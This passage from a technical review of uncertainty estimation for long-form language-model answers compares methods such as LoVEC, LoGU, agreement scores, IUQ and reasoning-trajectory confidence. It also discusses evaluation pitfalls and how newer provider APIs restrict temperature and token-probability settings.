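2. Reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely, then used the reward above. Two smaller models replaced the human reader. One extracted the possible answers from the text and the other gave each a probability.

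The trained model had a much lower ECE than a version trained only for accuracy, and its accuracy was at least as high. This held for both human and simulated readers, and the improvement carried over from trivia to science questions and to biographies of 500 people. The readers had to ignore what they already knew, so the result applies best to users who depend entirely on the model.

Some of the accuracy on biographies came from vagueness. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the model gave 75% confidence to his work as chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, but stated as certain the vaguer claim that he had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars. Band and colleagues attribute the unexpectedly high accuracy after the first stage to less precise claims.

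### Training for hedging phrases

In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to hedge about particular facts. They split a model's answers into claims, checked them against Wikipedia or search results, and made two altered versions of each answer. For the Varnholt biography, the good version would hedge about the year and the medal and keep the rest. The bad version would hedge about true claims, such as her birthplace, and state the false ones plainly. They first trained the model to imitate the good versions, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in a pair more likely. For DPO, they ranked the good version above the original answer and the original above the bad version.

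After training, the share of plainly stated claims that were true rose from 52% to 71% in biographies by Llama 3 8B and from 39% to 65% in those by Mistral 7B. Mistral's plainly stated false claims fell from 27.9 to 6.5 per answer, and its true ones fell from 17.7 to 12.3. It hedged only 6.3 times per answer after training, so it dropped most of the false claims instead of hedging them. Readers found answers most helpful when training aimed to hedge about 20% of the claims, and less helpful and less fluent when the target was 60%.

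The same group later used the questions from *UNCLE* to compare prompting with training. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on long answers. The last column is the share of all facts that the model either knew and stated correctly or didn't know and hedged.

| Method | Unknown facts hedged | Known facts stated correctly | Handled well overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to hedge | 1.1% | 81.6% | 50.7% |
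| Instruction plus ten examples | 12.5% | 75.8% | 51.5% |
| Training on short answers | 13.4% | 73.7% | 50.5% |
| Training on long answers | 40.7% | 57.6% | 51.1% |
| Training on both | 34.2% | 65.7% | 53.6% |

Training on long answers made the model hedge about far more of what it didn't know but also state fewer of the facts it did know, and the overall figure barely changed. This tradeoff can still be worthwhile for someone who would rather miss a true claim than read a false one. Training on short answers didn't transfer well to long ones, which is a reason to doubt that good results on trivia will carry over to biographies.

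### Training for a number after each sentence

LoVEC trains a model to write a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. Numbers are easier for a program to use than phrases, and they leave the wording of the answer alone. A checker with access to evidence rates how accurate each sentence is, $f_i$, and the reward depends on how well the stated confidence $c_i$ matches (both rescaled to run from 0 to 1):

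$$r = \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 + \frac{f_i\ln c_i + (1-f_i)\ln(1-c_i)}{R_{\max}}\right).$$

The constants $\lambda$ and $R_{\max}$ only set the scale. For the false sentence about the medal, $f_i$ is 0, so a confidence of 0.9 makes the numerator −2.30, while 0.2 makes it −0.22. For the sentence with one true and one false claim, $f_i$ might be 0.5, and the best confidence is then also 0.5. The code also stretches the reward and adds a small bonus for accurate text, so honest scores are only approximately optimal. Linear and quadratic rewards gave worse calibration in the experiments.

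Zhang and colleagues used two training methods after a first round of imitation. In one, called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a frozen copy of the model checks them against the evidence, and training favours those with above-average rewards. The other, called DPO, uses pairs of answers that have identical sentences but different scores. The scores in one answer come from GPT-4o's fact-checking, and those in the other are random.

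They tested the models on two tasks. In free-form tagging, the model writes the answer and the scores together. In iterative tagging, the text is fixed and the model scores one sentence at a time, given the earlier sentences and their scores. The table shows results for iterative tagging of biographies with Llama 3 8B. All figures are percentages. Rank correlation measures how well the scores order sentences by accuracy.

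| Score | Rank correlation | ECE-M |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no training | 10.8 | 25.3 |
| LUQ | 63.8 | 29.5 |
| LoVEC, imitation only | 56.0 | 25.8 |
| LoVEC with GRPO | 64.7 | 4.2 |
| LoVEC with DPO | 65.6 | 7.3 |

Training with LoVEC made stated confidence far more useful, but nearly all of its gain over LUQ was in calibration. The comparison with LUQ favours LoVEC, because LoVEC was trained on thousands of checked answers and LUQ used none. Rescaling LUQ's scores with the same labels might have closed much of the gap. Averaging the two methods' scores worsened calibration but raised the rank correlation on biographies to 72.5, so LUQ's agreement scores still added information.

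LoVEC's clearest advantage is speed. With Gemma 2 9B on one graphics processor, its free-form tagging of 792 answers was 20 times faster than LUQ, which has to generate and compare extra answers. This comparison excludes training, and the whole project took about 1,500 processor hours.

Published examples show both good and bad scores. In an answer about stiff person syndrome, the trained model gave 2 out of 10 to the false claim that antibiotics treat it. In an answer about *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a US Supreme Court case on scientific testimony, it gave 8 to the false claim that the ruling moved the evaluation of experts to a court-appointed panel. Three sentences later, it correctly described the trial judge as the gatekeeper and gave that claim 10.

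Later work trains the model to state its confidence as it reasons. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), the model lists separate claims with a confidence score for each, and the system can leave out claims with low scores.

### What an API user can do with these methods

All of this training changes a model's weights, which someone with only black-box access can't change. They can ask for numbers or hedges, but how good those are depends on how the provider trained the model. If the provider replaces the model, the new one may express confidence differently.

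A possible workaround is to use a trained open LoVEC model as a separate tagger, which would score the sentences of a biography from a commercial API. Iterative tagging already accepts fixed text, but the experiments used text from the tagger's own base model, so it is untested on another model's writing.

Some results on transfer between models are encouraging. Llama 2 could provide useful scores for GPT-4's multiple-choice answers, and the predictor by Pedapati and colleagues transferred from one model's answers to another's. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on hedging data made from Mistral's answers, the share of its hedges that were justified fell by only two to three percentage points. However, that experiment changed the source of the training data, not the source of the text being scored.

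As with surrogate scoring, the more serious limit is the smaller model's knowledge of the subject. Checking about 100 of the commercial model's answers would be enough for a first test.

### CAPR and the claim about earlier work

Chien and Huang (2025), in *CAPR* (confidence-aware prompt refinement), train a second model to rewrite the user's prompt. They don't change the answering model, so it can stay behind an API. The training reward depends on both the confidence and the accuracy of the answering model's sentences. The method also uses outside knowledge, an idea borrowed from systems that retrieve documents before answering. For example, a request for a biography of Varnholt might be rewritten as a more specific one that reflects what an archive says about her.

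Chien and Huang report that the refined prompts produced reliable answers with calibrated confidence. Outside knowledge can improve a score by making the answer more accurate or the confidence more realistic. A fair comparison would give the other methods the same knowledge. The benefit could be small for people the outside source doesn't cover.

They also say that earlier methods covered only white-box models and short answers, and that solutions for long answers from black-box models were very limited. Methods published by the end of 2024 contradict the first claim.

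| Access needed | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities or weights | P(True), the original semantic entropy | Claim-conditioned probability, *Linguistic Calibration*, *LoGU* |
| Text only | Tian and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues, Lin and colleagues | SelfCheckGPT, LUQ, pairwise agreement, graph closeness |

SelfCheckGPT had used text alone to score sentences in long passages two years before CAPR. The second part of the claim is more reasonable, because most of the methods in the last cell compare repeated answers. Before CAPR, studies of long answers from black-box models had mostly used stated confidence for secondary purposes. Jiang and colleagues included it as a baseline, and Mohri and Hashimoto used it to break ties between claims with equal support.

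## 2025 to 2026: the methods compared on the same long answers

Most researchers tested a new method on their own choice of models, prompts and labels, so an AUROC of 0.85 in one study and 0.75 in another might only mean that the first study used easier questions. Several later studies ran competing methods on the same answers. In February 2026, Bouchard and colleagues published the broadest comparison of black-box scores for long text.

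The researchers asked five models for 500 biographies from FActScore and for facts about 400 topics in science and geography. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, all since replaced by newer ones. The 400 topics are chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, 100 of each, chosen for their long Wikipedia articles. For each prompt, each model wrote a main answer and ten more. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the main answers into claims, left out subjective ones, and checked the rest against the topic's Wikipedia article. It judged 65% to 79% of the claims in biographies to be true, depending on the model, and 68% to 74% of the claims about science and geography.

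The study covers four kinds of score for a claim:

- Agreement is the average probability, according to an entailment classifier, that another answer entails the claim.
- Graph scores, such as closeness, use the links between claims and answers.
- For stated confidence, the model sees the claim and picks one of six phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
- For re-asking, a language model turns the claim into a question. The original model answers it six times, and the score is the similarity between the first answer and the other five.

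The table gives each method's range of AUROC across the five models. If a method has several versions, the range uses the version that did best with each model.

| Score | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Graph scores | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Re-asking | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Best score for whole sentences | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |

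Agreement came within 0.01 of the best score for every model on both datasets. Closeness had a clearer lead over counting in the tests by Jiang and colleagues, where each answer either supported a claim or didn't. This comparison uses the classifier's probabilities instead, so ties are rare, which may be why the graph added so little.

The choice of agreement formula mattered more. Restoring the classifier's "neutral" option, which LUQ leaves out, improved AUROC for every model on both datasets, for example from 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o's biographies. Going from one extra answer to three also raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, but going beyond five added less than 0.01.

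Bouchard and colleagues rank stated confidence above re-asking. This ranking clearly holds for science and geography, but on biographies re-asking did as well or better for three of the five models. The prompt may also have made stated confidence less accurate, since having only six phrases to choose from produces many ties. The order of agreement and stated confidence may differ for newer models, because Meyer and colleagues found the opposite order on short trivia questions in 2026.

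The labels contain some errors. When GPT-4o graded a sample of the same claims, it agreed with Gemini on 89% to 92% of them. The two agreed on only 82% to 85% of sentences, probably because a sentence can be partly true.

### Calibration and thresholds

None of these scores works well as a probability without adjustment. ECE was below 0.1 in only three of the 140 combinations of claim score, model and dataset. Agreement had an ECE of 0.10 to 0.15 on biographies and 0.14 to 0.17 on the other topics.

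Three of the graph scores were far worse, with ECEs of about 0.6 to 0.8, although they ranked claims reasonably well. One of them is PageRank, whose scores add up to 1 across all the points in a graph. For a biography by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the graph has about 66 distinct claims and about ten answers, so the average score is close to 0.01. Since 72% of the claims are true, ECE has to be about 0.71, which is the figure in the study. A user with some labelled claims could fix this by rescaling the scores.

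Someone who only wants to flag claims needs a threshold, not a calibrated score, and ideally one that also works on new topics. Using answers by Llama 4, Bouchard and colleagues chose thresholds on one dataset and applied them to the other. They measured F1, which balances the share of accepted claims that are true against the share of true claims that are accepted. When claims were scored by agreement, F1 on biographies fell from 0.840 with a threshold chosen on biographies to 0.812 with one chosen on science and geography. F1 on science and geography fell from 0.844 to 0.829 when the threshold came from biographies instead. They conclude that thresholds transfer well.

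These figures are less reassuring than they look. With 68.6% of the biography claims true, accepting every claim gives a precision of 0.686 and a recall of 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.686}{1 + 0.686} = 0.814.$$

On the science and geography dataset, accepting everything gives an F1 of about 0.847. The borrowed thresholds were therefore no better than no threshold, and on science and geography the dataset's own threshold was no better either. The thresholds for re-asking transferred almost perfectly, with an F1 of about 0.81 and 0.84 on the two datasets, probably because they accepted nearly everything.

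Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, used a stricter test, though only on short answers. They set thresholds to catch chosen shares of errors, then measured the average gap between the target share and the share actually caught. With Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, the gap for semantic entropy was 0.035 when the thresholds were set on other TriviaQA questions and 0.073 when they were set on maths problems. For stated confidence, the gaps were 0.172 and 0.280. Most of the 19 methods were highly sensitive to this kind of change in the questions used to set the threshold.

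Typing errors and earlier chat messages did little harm, but an instruction to answer confidently could make scores less informative. Methods that compare replies were less affected by this instruction than those based on token probabilities.

### Filtered answers and whole-answer scores

Deleting the lowest-scoring claims can improve a text even when the scores are poorly calibrated. When Bouchard and colleagues removed half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of true claims rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. For every 100 original claims, the filter deleted about 23 of the 28 false ones, but the other 27 claims it deleted were true. The researchers also warn that the filtered text sounds more confident than the original, so their software returns the original answer and all the scores alongside it.

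Scoring a whole answer requires a rule for combining the claim scores. Based on counts of supporting biographies, the five claims about Varnholt scored 1.0, 0.4, 0.4, 1.0 and 1.0, for an average of 0.76 and a minimum of 0.4. Averaging worked best overall in the experiments. The geometric mean and a rank-weighted average beat it in only about a fifth of cases. Taking the minimum lowered the correlation with accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

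The minimum does badly partly because one unusually low score can determine it. Suppose each claim in a flawless 25-claim answer has an independent 5% chance of appearing in none of the other answers. The chance that at least one claim scores 0 is then $1 - 0.95^{25}$, or 72%. The test also favours averaging, because it measures accuracy as the share of true claims. The experiment didn't test how well the methods detect whether an answer contains any error.

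The table shows the correlation between whole-answer scores and the share of true claims. The first three scores are averages over claims, and the last two apply to the text as a whole. BERTScore measures the similarity of whole answers.

| Score | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.56–0.73 | 0.09–0.50 |
| Closeness | 0.57–0.74 | 0.14–0.52 |
| Re-asking | 0.36–0.61 | 0.37–0.61 |
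| Similarity of whole answers | 0.54–0.67 | −0.22–0.21 |
| Average token probability | 0.03–0.56 | 0.00–0.50 |

Agreement was much less useful on science and geography. An answer of 150 words can cover only a small part of what is known about a chemical element, so accurate answers may share few facts. A version of agreement that only penalises contradictions did better there, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.58. Re-asking was the worst way to rank claims, but it had the highest correlation for three of the five models. Averaging the scores of almost 30 claims may cancel out errors in the individual scores.

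### Omissions and combined scores

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* bears on a question left open by the earlier agreement methods, which is whether an answer that omits a claim should count against it. One score is the share of all the extra answers that support the claim. The other ignores omissions:

$$C = \frac{\text{answers that support the claim}}{\text{answers that support it} + \text{answers that conflict with it}}.$$

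The study compares both with three ways of asking the model about the claim. Two are versions of P(True), one with the original text as context and one without, and they need token probabilities. In the third, the model gives a rating from 0 to 10. The table gives AUROC averaged over Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. WildHallu contains questions about people and things that came up in real conversations with chatbots.

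| Score | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support among all answers | 0.829 | 0.798 | 0.819 |
| Support, ignoring omissions | 0.649 | 0.610 | 0.647 |
| P(True) with context | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.815 |
| P(True) without context | 0.751 | 0.704 | 0.782 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 0.668 | 0.658 | 0.728 |

Ignoring omissions removed more than half of the score's advantage over chance on all three datasets. In these answers, the harm from accepting invented details evidently outweighed the benefit of keeping true ones, like Varnholt's degree. GPT-4o checked the claims with Google as well as Wikipedia, so gaps in Wikipedia are unlikely to explain a difference of this size.

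The ratings again show why ECE isn't enough on its own. For Qwen2 on LongFact, they had the lowest ECE of all the confidence scores, only 0.035, but an AUROC of 0.626.

P(True) and ratings were better calibrated in larger models, while agreement stayed about the same. The gap between asking and sampling may therefore be smaller for the strongest models than for these three.

Combining a score based on asking with one based on agreement improved calibration, whereas combining two of the same kind helped little. The study also proposes lowering the combined score $C$ when its two parts, $A$ and $B$, disagree:

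$$C' = C\,(1 - k\,|A - B|).$$

With the suggested $k$ of 0.02, scores of 0 and 1 combine to 0.49, and scores of 0.4 and 0.6 combine to 0.498. A plain average gives 0.5 in both cases, so the adjustment does little more than break ties.

Bakman and colleagues combined all 19 of their methods on short answers, using 100 labelled questions to put the scores on the same scale. They measured the results with the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how quickly accuracy rises as the least confident answers are removed. The ratio is 0 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. For GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA, a simple average of the methods reached 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the best single method. For Llama 3 8B on maths problems, the average lowered the ratio from 0.72 to 0.62, while a linear model trained on the same 100 questions reached 0.73.

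### IUQ

Agreement fails when several answers share the same invented premise. Llama 3.3 70B wrote five biographies of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, and three of them made him an Irish architect. One added a firm, a landmark tower and two awards, and all 11 of its claims were false. IUQ, short for Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification, adds questions to agreement in order to catch such cases. Fan and colleagues published it in April 2026. It works in five steps:

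1. The model writes five answers to the prompt and splits each one into claims, $c_1, c_2, \dots$, in order.
2. It counts the share of the answers that entail each claim. This is the agreement, $S(c_i)$.
3. It writes up to three questions about each claim and answers each question three times in a separate session.
4. It estimates what percentage of the biography up to and including the claim conflicts with the new answers. One minus the average conflict is the claim's faithfulness, $F(c_i)$.
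5. It adds up the unfaithfulness of this claim and all earlier ones, with less weight for claims further back:

$$W(c_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \bigl(1 - F(c_j)\bigr)\,e^{-\lambda(i-j)}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how quickly the effect of an early error fades. The claim that Byrne is an architect had an agreement of 0.60. When the model was asked only about his profession, it answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. It rated these answers as 50%, 100% and 100% in conflict with the claim, so faithfulness was $1 - 2.5/3$, or 0.17. The 50% is odd, since the answer "architect" matches the claim. The low faithfulness then lowers the confidence in every claim that follows from the false profession.

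The last step is to combine the two quantities, and here the printed formula seems to be wrong. It defines the uncertainty of a claim as

$$U(c_i) = S(c_i)\cdot W(c_i).$$

A claim that no answer supports has an $S$ of 0, so its uncertainty would be 0, the lowest possible, and more support would raise it. The formula doesn't work as a confidence score either, because a claim that fits every new answer, with no earlier conflicts, has a $W$ of 0 and would get a confidence of 0. The appendix describes the opposite effect, in which low faithfulness reduces the weight of agreement and raises uncertainty, but it gives no corrected formula. Multiplying $S$ by a factor that falls as $W$ rises, such as $e^{-W}$, would match that description. The experiments probably used something like this, since the results below are better than those of agreement alone. Testing an implementation of IUQ on a few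 labelled claims before using it would show whether it gives correct claims lower uncertainty than false ones.

Fan and colleagues tested six models on 50 biographies and 50 LongFact questions with their own Wikipedia pages. The table gives average AUROC. The averages for the first three scores leave out GPT-4o because those scores require more information about tokens than was available for that model.

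| Score | Needs token probabilities | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the claim's tokens | Yes | 0.620 | 0.552 |
| Highest entropy of any token in the claim | Yes | 0.638 | 0.543 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Yes | 0.651 | 0.533 |
| Entropy of the new short answers | Yes | 0.705 | 0.600 |
| Agreement | No | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Closeness | No | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| IUQ | No | 0.864 | 0.740 |

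IUQ improved on agreement by 0.03 on biographies and 0.02 on LongFact. It beat agreement for every model on both datasets, but on GPT-4o's biographies it only equalled closeness (0.748 and 0.749). With 50 topics per dataset, gains this small are uncertain. The published confidence intervals are for a different measure, and they treat thousands of claims as independent even though claims about the same person share many of their errors.

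Most of the benefit comes from the check for conflicts. When Fan and colleagues stopped early errors from affecting later claims, average AUROC for four of the models fell only from 0.856 to 0.849 on biographies and from 0.738 to 0.733 on LongFact. They also tried comparing the new answers with the claims after the one being scored, instead of the claims up to and including it. This lowered AUROC on biographies for all six models, which they take as evidence that models invent details to fit what they have already written. But the change also removed the claim itself from the comparison, which alone could explain the drop.

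### Token probabilities on long text

The IUQ results are the clearest evidence that token probabilities stop being useful in long text. On LongFact, the three scores taken from the original text were barely better than chance, including claim-conditioned probability, which did no better than the two simpler scores.

A model's probabilities are more useful when it is asked a direct question. In *Atomic Calibration*, P(True) with context performed almost as well as agreement on WildHallu, and slightly better for Llama 3 8B, but it was well behind on biographies. The usefulness of token probabilities also varies between providers. In the whole-answer tests by Bouchard and colleagues, average token probability correlated with accuracy at 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini's biographies and 0.03 for those by either Gemini model.

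For someone with only black-box access, this means that a few more answers would often be more useful than the missing token probabilities. White-box access could still be worth having, since the comparison was unequal, with several of the token scores using one answer and agreement using five or more. Bouchard and colleagues also left out most white-box methods and acknowledge that some could do better than the ones they tested.

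### Why re-asking helps in some studies and not in others

Re-asking had the highest AUROC in a small test by Farquhar and colleagues and improved agreement in IUQ, but Bouchard and colleagues found that it ranked claims poorly. Part of the disagreement comes from the different baselines. Farquhar and colleagues compared re-asking with P(True) and a direct question to the model, but not with counting the answers that support a claim. On biographies, Bouchard and colleagues found re-asking about equal to stated confidence.

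How each method uses the new answers probably matters more. Suppose the original text falsely claims that Varnholt joined the coastal survey in 1951, but the model answers 1954 every time it is asked directly. The score used by Bouchard and colleagues compares the new answers only with each other. They all match, so the false claim gets the highest possible score. Farquhar and colleagues include the original claim with the new answers, so "1951" forms its own group and uncertainty rises. IUQ would record a conflict.

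Results from Bakman and colleagues support this explanation. They adapted methods for short answers to claims from 50 biographies and 50 LongFact answers, in three ways:

- They kept the original prompt and treated the claim as the model's reply to it.
- They wrote a question for the claim and treated the claim as the reply.
- They wrote a question and had the model answer it again. If the new answer didn't match the claim, the claim got the highest uncertainty. If it did, they applied the method to the new answer.

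The third way generally worked best and the first worked worst. Using five questions instead of one nearly always helped, and averaging over the questions was better than taking the highest or lowest result. All the methods did worse here than on short questions such as those in TriviaQA.

The size of the claims matters too. Farquhar and colleagues used claims that could contain several facts, while Bouchard and colleagues split the text as finely as possible and wrote one question for each piece. A small claim often leads to a question with several correct answers, like the one about Katherine Ryan's profession. If the question covers a whole sentence that lists all her professions, only the complete list is correct. On biographies, re-asking had a higher AUROC for sentences than for claims with all five models, even though sentences were harder to score by agreement. Each sentence had two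 questions, though, which may account for some of the difference.

Questions with several correct answers are also less of a problem when re-asking only adjusts another score. One invented award in the Byrne biography had a faithfulness of 0.72, because a person can win several awards and the new answers named others. But its agreement was low, since only one of the five biographies mentioned it. The false claim about his profession had the opposite pattern, with fairly high agreement and low faithfulness. When Fan and colleagues used the entropy of the new answers alone, AUROC on biographies was 0.705, far below the 0.833 for agreement. Their results are therefore consistent with those of Bouchard and colleagues. Re-asking gives a weak score by itself, but it can correct a stronger one if it checks the new answers against the claim.

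### Beyond encyclopedic facts

All of these comparisons used questions that an encyclopedia could answer, and the answers were fairly short, averaging between 80 and 156 words in the study by Bouchard and colleagues. The usual entailment classifiers can't read several pages at once. The software that accompanies the study now lets users have a language model judge entailment when answers are too long for the classifier, according to CVS Health's *Release Notes*.

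Even a change of encyclopedic topic had a large effect. Agreement separated true claims from false ones less well on science and geography than on biographies, and IUQ's AUROC was 0.12 lower on LongFact. Biographies cover both famous and obscure people, so a score can do well partly by separating the famous from the obscure. This helps less when all the topics are well documented.

Agreement may also be a poor measure of confidence when the text consists of arguments. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2025) covers systems that decide whether a claim is true by having a model write arguments about it and weighing them by confidence. Across 36 combinations of dataset, model and settings, asking the model directly for its confidence led to more accurate decisions than semantic entropy, eccentricity or LUQ. Two sound arguments for the same conclusion can make different points,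 so their lack of agreement is weak evidence against either.

None of the comparisons included code, agent transcripts or open-ended advice, so extending their results to these relies on reasoning from how the methods work.

Code has no obvious equivalent of a claim. Testing entailment between the texts of two functions would also be misleading, because two correct functions for sorting dates may share hardly any lines, and a single different comparison sign can make one of two nearly identical functions wrong. A user could instead run several versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs, which keeps only the method's idea of agreement. The model's written explanation of the code is closer to the text in these studies, since it makes statements that can be true or false.

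An agent transcript records a model working through a task in many steps, for example by searching the web and editing files. Its most important claims are often about that one run, such as that all the tests passed. A second run may go differently, so its transcript can contradict the first even if both are accurate. The log of what the tools returned contains the evidence for such a claim, so checking the claim against the log is more direct than sampling. Some steps, such as sending an email, also can't be repeated just to get a confidence score. IUQ's idea that an early error should lower confidence in later claims seems well suited to agents, but its small contribution on biographies is a poor guide to how much it would help.

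Advice mixes facts with judgements. If someone asks whether to fix the interest rate on a mortgage, the methods can score a claim about early repayment charges, but Bouchard and colleagues would exclude the recommendation as subjective. If ten replies all recommend a fixed rate, the advice is consistent but could still be bad for this borrower. The most serious fault might be a missing question, such as whether the borrower plans to move next year, which scores for the claims in the reply can't reflect.

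## 2025 to 2026: fewer API controls and the cost of each method

Many tests of agreement set a sampling temperature, and some of the scores they compared needed token probabilities. Since 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have restricted or removed these features on newer models. Most of these models generate reasoning text before they answer, and the user may never see it.

### Token probabilities and temperature

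OpenAI first tied temperature and logprobs to reasoning effort, which controls how much working text the model writes. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.2 accepts these settings only when the effort is "none", the default, and requests that include them at any other effort fail. The original GPT-5 models, including GPT-5-mini, always reject them. Wang and Zhang tested GPT-5-mini, so they presumably sampled its repeated replies at the default temperature.

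GPT-6.2 has no such exception. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to leave out temperature and logprobs, and to replace a reasoning effort of "none" with "low". Developers can therefore no longer turn reasoning off to get token probabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists "low" as the lowest effort for that model.

OpenAI's general API reference, *Create chat completion*, still lists logprobs and a temperature between 0 and 2, but it carries a warning that support differs by model. Some of the models that return logprobs are also scheduled for shutdown. GPT-4o-mini, whose token probabilities Bouchard and colleagues tested, will shut down on 14 January 2027.

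Anthropic restricted sampling settings in spring 2026. Its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) mention only "API breaking changes" in the 16 April entry for Claude Opus 4.7. According to the 28 May entry for Opus 4.8, requests to either model fail if they change the temperature from its default, or change top_p or top_k, which limit sampling to the most likely tokens. The same rule applied to Sonnet 5 from its launch on 30 June, and on 7 October Anthropic warned that these settings can cause errors on Haiku 5.5. The older Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts them, since a November note describes how they affect its text watermark. Claude's API returned no token probabilities in 2023, and none of these launch entries announces them.

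Google deprecated the same three settings on 21 July 2026, according to the Gemini API changelog from Google (2026). Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores them, and according to Google's guide to the model, future generations will return an error. Gemini 3.7 Flash also ignores them, according to Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*. Token probabilities are available only for requests that go through Google's Vertex AI platform and return the whole reply at once, according to the documentation of Pydantic, which makes a Python library for calling models. This is a general rule for the library and doesn't establish that Gemini 4 returns them.

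Older Gemini models offer more control, but new users may not be able to use them. Sample code in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets a temperature of 0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Bouchard and colleagues included in their comparison. Since 18 September, Google has limited the 2.5 models to their existing users.

An API that silently ignores a setting is riskier than one that returns an error. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to models from many companies, drops temperature from requests to Sonnet 5 without warning. Someone could run SelfCheckGPT there with the main answer at temperature 0 and the samples at 1, without knowing that all of them came from the same setting.

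### Agreement at a fixed temperature

Agreement methods can still run without a temperature setting, as long as the replies vary. The user loses control over how much they vary. If $p_k$ is the probability of option $k$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose a model at temperature 1 has a 0.9 probability of writing that Varnholt moved to the coastal survey in 1951 and a 0.1 probability of writing 1954. The table shows the chance that at least one of five new biographies contradicts the wrong year, if all five mention the move.

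| Temperature | Probability of 1951 | Chance of at least one 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 41% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 76% |

A user who can set the temperature might raise it until doubtful facts start to vary between samples. If the temperature is fixed, the user can see more variation only by paying for more samples. A threshold chosen on one model may also fail on its successor if the default behaviour differs.

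The main answer, which SelfCheckGPT generates at temperature 0, is the easiest part of the method to replace. LUQ scores every reply against all the others, so any reply can serve as the main answer, including the one the others support most.

### Does training make replies too similar?

Reinforcement learning could make this problem worse. One common form rewards good outputs but penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of output $y$, $r(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

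$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the model gives 1951 and 1954 a probability of 0.5 each before training, and the reward for 1951 is higher by 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of 1951 by $e^2$, or 7.4, which raises its probability to 0.88. The chance that five new replies all give 1951 rises from 3% to 53%. The extra agreement would be useful if the reward came from a reliable fact-checker, because replies would agree more often when they were right. It would be misleading if the reward came from people who preferred a fluent answer and never checked the year.

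There is some evidence of this concentration in short answers, where Kadavath and colleagues and Tian and colleagues both found poorly calibrated probabilities in models trained on human preferences. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected this with a temperature of 2.5, but users of GPT-6.2 can't apply that setting, and even the general OpenAI reference lists a maximum of 2. Neither experiment measured how much long answers vary, so the size of the effect on biographies is uncertain.

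Xiong and colleagues found that rewording the prompt, a possible substitute for raising the temperature, worked no better on GPT-3.5 than repeating the same prompt. The model's replies already varied at the temperature they used, so rewording might help more with a model that keeps producing nearly the same text.

Rewording a prompt can also change which facts a long answer includes. If one version of the prompt asks about Varnholt's career and another about her life, the second set of biographies may include her birthplace more often. This would lower the agreement score for her birthplace, and the difference between the prompts would be mistaken for doubt about that fact. The reworded prompts should all request the same facts, such as birthplace, education, career and awards.

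To avoid repeated sampling, the user can turn a claim into a question and request several candidate answers with probabilities in one reply, as VPD does for short questions.

### Confidence from visible reasoning

If the reasoning itself is readable, a score can use it as well as the final answer. Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, test whether a model's reasoning moves towards one answer before the model states it. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on multiple-choice questions from medical exams (MedQA) and difficult science tests (GPQA Diamond). The method works as follows:

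1. The model receives the question without its options and writes four separate pieces of reasoning at temperature 0.7.
2. A program cuts each piece into overlapping windows of 30 words, and an embedding model turns each window into a list of numbers.
3. The program measures the cosine distance between the second-to-last window and each answer option. A smaller distance means a more similar meaning.
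4. It averages the distances over the four pieces and picks the closest option.

If $D_j$ is the average distance to option $j$ and $\hat y$ is the closest option, its confidence is

$$C = \frac{e^{\beta D_{\hat y}}}{\sum_j e^{\beta D_j}}.$$

The slope $\beta$ is fitted to questions with known answers, and it is negative because nearer options are more likely to be right. With distances of 0.30, 0.36, 0.40 and 0.42 and an invented slope of −30, the nearest option gets a confidence of about 0.80.

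The choice of window matters because the end of the reasoning often just repeats the answer. On GPQA Diamond, the fitted slope was positive for both models in the last window, so being close to an option there no longer suggested that it was correct. The slope was strongly negative in the second-to-last window and even more negative in the one before it.

This score alone had an AUROC of 0.82 for Gemini and 0.75 for Claude on the medical questions, and 0.71 and 0.75 on the science questions. Agreement among the final answers in the same four replies had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.63. But the comparison puts agreement at a disadvantage, because the target was whether the option closest to the reasoning was correct, and that option could differ from the replies' most common answer.

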